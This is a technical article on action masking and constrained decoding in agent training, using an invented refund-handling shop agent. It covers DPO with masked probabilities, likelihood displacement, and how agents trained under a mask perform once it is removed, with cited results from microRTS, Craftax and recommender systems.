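The unmasked loss falls because the rejected refund has become ten times less likely. This is a real improvement for a sampler that conditions on whole calls. Under a token mask, however, the agent's behaviour doesn't change, because it still picks `refund` first 90% of the time and still has to name a real order.

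With token-masked probabilities in both models, the margin can grow only if the agent changes how it chooses between legal tokens. For example, raising the probability of choosing `search` first from 10% to 50% gives a margin of 2.2. This version is therefore a better fit for an agent that will run under a token mask, when both outputs are legal. The trainer has to rebuild or load the mask for every token of every pair, using the order data from when the pair was made.

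Masking only the policy also gives a valid loss for legal pairs, but it regularizes the policy toward the reference's distribution over whole legal calls. In the example, the margin starts at −4.5 even though the two models are identical, which a developer who expects zero might mistake for a bug. If the preferred and rejected calls were swapped, the margin would start at +4.5 and the update would be weaker.

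*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), which compares agents by the KL divergence between their action distributions, uses token-masked probabilities for a similar reason: they describe what the agent sends to the environment. It also sums the probabilities of all token sequences that produce the same action, whereas a DPO trainer normally scores only the stored sequence.

Published tests of DPO with constrained decoding seem scarce, and these conclusions rest on derivations and a constructed example. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same legal pairs, one with masked probabilities and one with unmasked probabilities, and compare their success under the mask. If most legal masses are close to 1, the two copies should behave almost identically.

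### Illegal rejected outputs

Developers often have many illegal outputs from failed rollouts, but these do not work as the rejected half of a preference pair under a mask, because the mask gives them probability zero. If only the policy is masked, the margin is infinite and the loss is zero before training starts, so the pair does not change the policy. If both the policy and the reference model are masked, the program subtracts infinity from infinity and gets "not a number".

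Replacing minus infinity with a large negative constant avoids the error message, but the illegal logit still receives no gradient. The gradient still raises each legal logit at that position in proportion to its probability, even though the preference pair contains no information about which legal action is better.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows why the loss is zero. DPO's loss is lowest when the rejected output's probability is near zero, regardless of the preferred output's probability. A mask pushes the rejected output's probability to that level without any learning.

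Preference pairs that include an illegal output need unmasked probabilities from both the policy and the reference model. These pairs are useful only if the agent will sometimes run without the mask, or if the developer wants the policy to put more probability on legal outputs so that the mask has less to correct.

### Building the pairs

The shop needs different pairs for quality and for format.

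| Preferred | Rejected | What the pair can teach | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 refund | $100 refund | The right amount | Token-masked |
| Search after a mistyped order number | Refund on a guessed order | When to search | Token-masked |
| Amount `70` | Amount `"seventy"` | The required type | Unmasked |
| $70 refund | $700 refund that the mask blocks | The limit | Unmasked |
| $70 refund | $100 refund with a missing brace | Mostly the format | Better as two pairs |

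In the last row, the outputs differ in both amount and format, and DPO doesn't identify which difference mattered to the reviewer. The gradient of a pair is proportional to σ(−*β* × margin), so it shrinks as the margin grows. Suppose the model learns to avoid the missing brace, and this alone adds 40 nats to the margin. With *β* = 0.1, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.018, so the pair contributes little gradient before the model has learned anything about the amount.

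The same thing can happen across a whole dataset if most pairs contain a format error, because the gradients from those pairs dominate the early updates. DPO therefore needs separate accuracy figures for format and quality, as a reward model does. The two outputs in a format pair should have identical content, while those in a quality pair should both be legal and similar in length.

For quality pairs, the rejected output should be a mistake the agent might really make. Zheng and colleagues describe a recommendation method, S-DPO, that gives more weight to wrong items the model still scores highly. In the shop, this weighting favours a $100 refund as the rejected output over a $3 refund, which the agent would rarely choose.

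Failed attempts at whole tasks can also supply preference pairs. *VAM* describes Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), published in 2024, which alternates between collecting the agent's failures and training on pairs that contrast them with higher-reward attempts. If the sampler is masked during collection, every failure consists of legal calls, so each pair compares choices among legal calls. Without a mask, some attempts fail because of a single malformed call, and the rejected half of the pair also includes all the sensible calls before it. Developers can reduce this problem by pairing only the calls that follow a shared beginning, since identical tokens in identical contexts cancel in the margin.

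Evidence from recommender systems suggests caution about using illegal outputs as negative examples at all. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that recommends videos on the platform Kuaishou by generating three tokens per video. There are far more possible token sequences than videos, so some sequences are illegal because they match no video. Reinforcement learning on predicted user preferences markedly increased these illegal outputs. The report attributes this to negative advantages, which concentrate most of the probability on the output the model currently favours and lower the probability of some legal tokens to the level of illegal ones.

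The OneRec developers responded with a format reward. They draw some of the samples at random, give each legal one an advantage of 1 and leave the illegal ones out of the loss, so the model learns the format only from positive examples. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) instead masks invalid tokens in both training and use. Every candidate is therefore valid, and the reward is needed only to distinguish between real items.

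### When both probabilities fall

DPO can make the preferred output less likely even as the loss falls, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. This can happen because the margin changes only with the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities. If the preferred output becomes four times less likely and the rejected one 40 times less likely, the margin rises by log 10 ≈ 2.3, and the lost probability moves to other outputs.

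The paper found the effect even in models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When the two answers were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the probabilities of both answers can fall in a 410-million-parameter model trained on a public set of human preferences, while probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident in. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the effect also appears on test data.

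Displacement can occur because a network shares parameters between outputs, so lowering the logit of one output can also lower the logits of similar ones. If every output had its own independent logit, a DPO update would raise the preferred output's logit and lower the rejected output's, without displacement. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves a version of displacement for a simple model that ignores word order, in which training moves probability away from the preferred output and towards sequences made only of the tokens that best distinguish it from the rejected one.

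A mask can hide what happens to two legal refunds, which are very similar outputs. In this invented example, the agent chooses once among a $70 refund, a $100 refund and various illegal outputs.

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| $70 refund, unmasked | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| $100 refund, unmasked | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Illegal outputs, unmasked | 0.60 | 0.945 |
| $70 refund with the mask | 50% | 91% |
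| $100 refund with the mask | 50% | 9% |

Training appears to have worked very well when the mask is on, but without it the agent is only a quarter as likely to make the correct refund as it was before training. The total probability the agent assigns to legal actions without the mask has dropped from 0.40 to 0.055, so any later update that leaves the mask out of the trainer will also do more damage.

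Masking the probabilities in the DPO loss doesn't reliably prevent probability from moving to illegal text. It removes the direct gradient on illegal logits, but those logits can still change through shared parameters, and a masked KL penalty wouldn't detect the change. The trainer should record the unmasked log-probability of both outputs and the probability mass on legal tokens along each. If the margin rises while the preferred output's log-probability falls, this indicates displacement. If the legal mass also falls, at least some of the probability is going to illegal text.

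Training can also shift probability from correct to incorrect legal outputs. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained recommenders with GRPO on five datasets of product reviews, using a search that could return only real products. On the office-products dataset, the share of cases with the correct product among the first ten results rose by 0.4 percentage points, but the share with it among the first 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%.

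Chen and colleagues trace the loss to negative advantages in their experiments. For each user, the training data contains one correct product, so the trainer penalises every other sampled product, including many that similar users went on to choose. Removing the negative advantages eliminated the loss in the longer list, but also the gain at the top. They also prove that the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective can't cause such a loss, so the fault lies in how training estimates the update. The KL penalty gave little protection because it covered only the sampled products and had a weight of 0.001, the usual value in this field.

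The same pattern could appear at the shop if reviewers always compare a refund with a free replacement and prefer the refund. The replacement is legal and sometimes better, but training would make the agent less likely to offer it to any customer with a broken product.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, out-of-rollout anchoring, adds a loss term for products that the policy didn't sample. For each prompt, the method draws some of these products and keeps them in the relative order the model gave them before reinforcement learning. On the office products, it recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points and kept the gain at the top of the list. On the other four datasets, the longer list returned to its earlier quality or slightly above it.

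Anchoring the order of legal outputs wouldn't by itself stop probability from moving to illegal text, because the order can stay the same while the total probability of legal outputs falls. A supervised loss on the preferred output, computed from unmasked probabilities, addresses this more directly. It raises the probability of the correct $70 refund, so the policy can't lower the loss just by making the probability of the $100 refund fall faster. The supervised loss needs a tuned weight, since a large one turns the training into imitation and weakens what the comparisons add.

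## Testing the agent without its mask

An agent that does well under a mask may fail without it. A developer might lose the mask by moving the agent from a simulator that lists the legal actions to a system that doesn't, or by switching to serving software without constrained decoding. Testing the agent without its mask shows how much of its good behaviour comes from the policy.

### Why masked training doesn't teach legality

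Under a correct mask, an illegal action's logit gets no gradient, so training never directly lowers it. The agent learns which legal actions are better, but the loss doesn't require it to distinguish states where an action is legal from states where it isn't.

Suppose `refund` is legal only after a search has found the order. Refunds often earn a reward in states after the search, so the logit of `refund` rises there. If the network represents the states before and after the search similarly, the logit also rises in the earlier states, where no update pushes it back down. Without the mask, the agent may try to refund before searching. Zabounidis and colleagues measured this effect in Craftax. Early in training, their masked agents gave `descend` a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was illegal.

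Language models have a similar problem with forced tokens, which add nothing to the masked gradient. The model therefore learns nothing directly about writing the key `amount` from a thousand successful refunds. If it gives `{"` a probability of 0.02 at the start of a call before training, it could give it about the same probability afterward.

### microRTS with the mask removed

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask on the harvesting task, then tested them without it. The last column gives the number of steps on which the agent picked a square without a unit it could command, in games of at most 200 steps.

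| Map | Return with the mask | Return without it | Invalid picks per game without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 33.53 | 81 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 25.93 | 137 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 17.32 | 166 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 17.37 | 151 |

On the three larger maps, agents trained with a mask and tested without it did far better than any agent trained with a penalty, none of which earned more than 1.00. On the smallest map, the mask-trained agents did worse than the best penalised agent, which earned 40.00.

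The agents kept some ability to pick valid squares without the mask. On the largest map, a random pick is valid about 0.3% of the time, while about a quarter of the trained agent's picks were valid, assuming its games lasted all 200 steps. Masked training can produce this improvement without changing the illegal logits, because it raises the logit of the worker's square. That logit has to rise by about 5.3 to give the square a quarter of the probability if the other 575 logits stay at their starting level.

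The mask also covered only two of the eight parts of an action. The agents had learned to choose the action type and the directions without a mask, so removing it didn't directly affect those choices. On the 16 × 16 map, only about 34 picks per game were valid, yet the agents earned 17 points.

### The collapse in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues found a much larger loss. In Craftax, agents trained only with masking scored 30.4 to 45.6 when given the true masks, but −0.9 without them for all three kinds of network. In MiniHack, their returns fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3.

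Craftax subtracts 0.1 for each health point lost, so an agent that loses nine health points and achieves nothing scores −0.9. After an illegal action, the agent is in almost the same state, so it is likely to choose the same action again and could keep repeating it until it dies.

Two details make the size of the collapse uncertain. With MiniHack's default penalty of 0.01, an agent that reached the staircase after 80 penalised attempts would score 0.2, so an agent with a low return may still have completed the task. The paper also lists these results under "predicted masks", although the masked-only agents had no trained predictor. If an untrained predictor supplied the masks, it may have blocked legal actions at random and caused part of the collapse.

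### What could explain the difference

The number of actions can't be the whole explanation, because MiniHack has only 11 actions and the microRTS agent chooses among up to 576 squares. It probably still matters within a single task. If a legal action's logit is 5 higher than the logit of every illegal action, the legal action gets 94% of the probability against 10 illegal actions but only 21% against 575. This fits the lower returns on the larger microRTS maps.

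A more convincing explanation is a combination of how much the mask covered and how often legality changed. In Craftax and MiniHack, the mask covered every action, and an action can be useful in one state and illegal in the next. In microRTS, the worker stays near the resources and the base, so a fixed preference for a few squares works well throughout the game.

Errors also have different consequences in each task. A wasted step in microRTS only delays the agent, which earns a point for each successful harvest. The Craftax agent has to stay alive and gather materials in the right order, while the MiniHack agent gets its only reward when it reaches the staircase.

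Architecture seems less important, because the Craftax agents collapsed with and without memory. Memory could still make errors worse, since a masked agent never trains on a history that contains a failed action. The microRTS agents trained for 500,000 steps and the Craftax agents for a billion, so the Craftax agents' logits had far more time to drift. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

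The shop agent resembles the Craftax agent in one important way, because its legal order numbers and amounts change with every customer.

### Predicting legality

The remedy that Zabounidis and colleagues propose is feasibility classification, which trains the network to predict which actions are legal. It works as follows:

1. The agent trains with the true mask, and the same rules label each action as legal or illegal.
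2. For each action, a small extra output layer, called a head, reads the network's features and predicts the probability that the action is legal.
3. The trainer adds the prediction loss, multiplied by 10, to the PPO loss. Its gradient also changes the shared features, so the network has to represent legal and illegal states differently.
4. The loss gives more weight to wrong predictions that would change the policy more.
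5. At deployment, the agent masks every action whose predicted probability of being legal is 0.5 or less.

The weight in step 4 is:

$$w_a(s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\bigl|\log\pi'(a\mid s)-\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)\bigr|$$

Here *π* is the unmasked policy, *π′* is the policy under the true mask, and *π̂* is the policy under the predicted mask. Both masks set illegal logits to −20 instead of minus infinity, so the weight stays finite. The trainer rescales the weights in each state to sum to one, then multiplies each by the focal loss, −(1 − *p*)² log *p*, where *p* is the probability the head gave to the correct label. The focal loss is about 0.001 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.59 when *p* is 0.3, so predictions that are already good contribute little.

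Suppose the unmasked policy gives the $70 refund a probability of 0.60, the final reply 0.30, and the search and the illegal $700 refund 0.05 each. The predictor wrongly marks both the $70 refund and the search as illegal. If each action's logit equals the logarithm of its probability, the $70 refund gets 90% of the weight and the search gets 6%. The loss therefore gives more weight to the error that would change the agent's behaviour more.

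The same weighting corrects the damage from masked training. If the policy gives the illegal $700 refund a probability of 0.97 and the predictor marks it as legal, that error gets nearly all the weight.

### Results with predicted masks

The table gives scores in Craftax. "Focal" uses the focal loss with equal weights for all actions, and "weighted" uses the formula above.

| Network | Trained and run without a mask | Focal, predicted mask | Weighted, predicted mask | Weighted, true mask |
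|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 13.7 | 28.6 | 28.7 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 27.5 | 36.4 | 38.1 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 21.2 | 43.2 | 48.8 |

The weighting about doubled the scores of the feedforward and hybrid agents under predicted masks. The hybrid agent with the predictor scored 48.8 with true masks and 43.2 with predicted masks, a drop of about 11%. The paper reports a 2% drop from deploying without true masks because it compares 43.2 with 43.9, the score of an agent trained without any mask.

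With masking alone, the network's features in states where an action was legal had a correlation of about 0.8 or higher with its features in states where the action was illegal. With the weighted predictor, the correlation was about 0.4. For `descend`, it was also low, about 0.3, in agents trained without a mask, so a predictor isn't the only way to separate the states.

The predictors were 99% accurate, but a predictor that called every action illegal would be 81% to 88% accurate, because usually only five to eight of Craftax's 43 actions are legal. A 99% accurate predictor would also make at least one mistake in 35% of states (1 − 0.99⁴³) if its errors were independent. Accuracy on rare, essential actions is therefore worth reporting separately.

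The researchers also trained two agents, each with a mask predictor, giving one the true mask during training and the other no mask. The two performed about equally well when run with predicted masks. Masked training therefore has little lasting benefit in Craftax if the agent will eventually run without true masks and there is enough time to train.

The method needs correct legality labels during training, and the tests covered only discrete actions with symbolic observations. It is most useful when a simulator can compute which actions are legal but the real system, such as a robot, can't. Before deployment, a developer can compare its legality predictions with the true rules and correct the errors.

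Earlier learned masks often had a broader aim. In *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018), Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues trained an Action Elimination Network to reduce the set of actions in text games. Zabounidis and colleagues describe the network as learning to suppress suboptimal actions. Such a mask can block a useful action by mistake, as in the earlier example of `search`.

### Training the unmasked policy on masked rollouts

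A developer can also keep sampling with the mask but train the policy to work without it. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares two such methods in Gym-μRTS. The off-policy method samples from the masked policy and updates the unmasked one, using the ratio of their probabilities to correct for the difference. The composite method improves the masked policy while lowering the probability of illegal actions. The off-policy method did best overall, even with the mask removed, but the paper recommends the composite method for more complex tasks.

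The paper also argues that naive masking is a valid way to improve both policies at once. This conclusion needs some caution, because the extra term in naive masking raises the legal mass only when the advantage is positive. A separate loss of −log *Z*, where *Z* is the legal mass, raises *Z* regardless of the advantage. This loss needs no predictor, but its weight needs tuning.

As in ordinary masked training, the agent never practises responding to a rejected call.

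### Changed schemas, new tools and unmasked servers

Language models' earlier training usually includes a lot of JSON, so removing a syntax mask may do much less damage than removing a game agent's mask. Facts that appear only in the mask are a bigger problem. If the $100 limit and the customer's order numbers are in the mask but not in the prompt or a search result, the unmasked model can only guess them.

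When the shop renames `amount` to `amount_usd`, a masking engine enforces the new name as soon as it loads the new schema. The model may still give the old name a higher probability, and masked training may not have prepared it for the change. GrammarRL, for example, needs new training for each new grammar. Tuccio and colleagues used the mask in all their main tests, so their results don't show how their models would behave without it.

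Evidence on transfer to unseen schemas is mixed. Hu and Wu describe their results as such transfer, reporting a structural accuracy of 89.7% on recipes, 85.4% on mathematics answers in JSON and 91.2% on function calls. But they also warn that the model may perform poorly on entirely new schemas unless it is retrained. It is also unclear whether a single recipe-trained model produced all three results. They propose training on many different schemas and including the schema in the prompt.

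Earlier results from Lu and colleagues support this approach, because training on a variety of schemas also improved their models' scores on a separate tool-call benchmark.

A mask can permit a new tool without making the agent likely to use it. Suppose the shop adds `replace(order_id)`, and the model gives it a probability of 0.001. If all the other choices are legal too, the mask leaves that probability unchanged. The agent needs a clear description of the tool, and probably some training on when to use it.

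On a server without constrained decoding, even a low error rate matters. About 8% of the outputs from Hu and Wu's model didn't parse. One retry would reduce that to about 0.6% if the errors were independent, but a prompt that causes an error once is likely to cause it again. Hu and Wu found that failed outputs tended to have repairable faults, such as a missing closing brace, so a simple repair program could help.

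### A test protocol

For the shop agent, a useful test has five parts:

1. Run the same conversations with and without the mask, on a copy of the database. The refund tool should keep checking every call.
2. Record the legal mass at every token in the masked runs, and report it separately for tool names, keys, order numbers and amounts.
3. Count the forced tokens, and how often the model's own first choice at those positions was a different token. The schema largely determines the first number, while the second shows how much the model relies on the mask.
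4. Repeat the test with schemas the agent didn't train on. Change one thing at a time, such as a field name, a tool or a limit.
5. Test recovery from a rejected call separately. Unlimited retries can hide a high error rate.

The numbers in the following table are invented. Each row covers the same 400 conversations, and the agent gets no retries. The fourth column gives the share of the agent's refund calls that are fully legal without the mask. The last column gives the share of forced tokens in refund calls for which the model gave another token a higher probability.

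| Change to the shop | Success with the mask | Success without it | Legal refund calls without it | Lowest average legal mass | Forced tokens where the model preferred another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 82% | 98% | 0.98 (amount) | 0.1% |
| `amount` becomes `amount_usd` | 82% | 44% | 54% | 0.55 (key) | 3.8% |
| New tool `replace`, often the right choice | 51% | 50% | 98% | 0.98 (amount) | 0.1% |
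| Limit falls from $100 to $50 | 38% | 37% | 45% | 0.45 (amount) | 0.1% |

In the first row, the agent barely needs its mask. The two-point gap could be chance, because its standard error is about 2.7 points if the two sets of runs are independent.

The agent fails on the renamed field only when the mask is off. The legal mass is low at one key, where the model still gives the old name a higher probability. Averaged over all 15 tokens of the call, the legal mass would be about 0.97, which would hide the failure, so the test should report each field separately. Training on varied field names would address the problem.

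Adding the new tool lowers success equally with and without the mask, and nearly all refund calls remain legal. The agent can format calls correctly but doesn't choose the new tool when it should, so more training on legality wouldn't help.

Under the lower limit, legality is a problem even though the mask makes almost no difference to success. The legal mass at the amount is only 0.45. Without the mask, the refund tool rejects the $70 refund. With the mask, the agent pays $50 or less, which is legal but wrong. The forced-token count doesn't detect this failure because several amounts are still legal. The agent needs a legal way to pass the request to a supervisor, and training conversations where that is the right answer.

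### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the mask | The deployed system can compute the rules | The agent depends on the mask being present and correct |
| Anneal the mask | Illegal actions are safe to try late in training | The agent can change suddenly as the mask weakens |
| Mix in unmasked rollouts | A safe copy of the environment is available | Some rollouts fail early and teach little about the task |
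| Train a predictor | The rules are known in training but not in deployment | Prediction errors can block or allow the wrong action |

Keeping the mask is usually simplest for tool calls, because the shop can load its schema and order data wherever the agent runs. An unmasked test is still useful, since a server can fail to apply a grammar without reporting an error.

Annealing means weakening the mask gradually. The sampler subtracts a number *c* from every illegal logit, and the developer lowers *c* to zero during training. If the unmasked legal mass is *Z*, the probability of choosing a legal action is:

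$$\frac{Z}{Z+(1-Z)e^{-c}}$$

With *Z* = 0.02, the probability of a legal action is 99.8% at *c* = 10, 75% at *c* = 5 and 13% at *c* = 2. Lowering *c* steadily can therefore cause a sudden rise in illegal actions. Lowering it only while the rate of illegal actions stays below a set limit is safer, because the policy has time to raise *Z*. The trainer has to subtract the same *c* as the sampler, or the two will use different probabilities.

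Annealing the mask could avoid some of the suppression that occurs without one, because the agent starts attempting illegal actions only after it has reached the rare states where an essential action is legal. The studies above didn't test this, so a developer should record the probability of actions such as `refund` in states where they are correct.

Mixing unmasked rollouts into training lets the agent practise handling error messages from the start. The trainer must use masked probabilities for the masked rollouts and unmasked probabilities for the others. With GRPO, masked and unmasked rollouts should also be in separate groups. If the average reward is 0.8 for masked rollouts and 0.4 for unmasked ones, a shared average of 0.6 gives most masked rollouts a positive advantage simply because they had a mask, which adds noise to the update.

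A predictor makes little sense for the shop's refund limit, because the refund tool can read the exact limit and the supervisor's approval.
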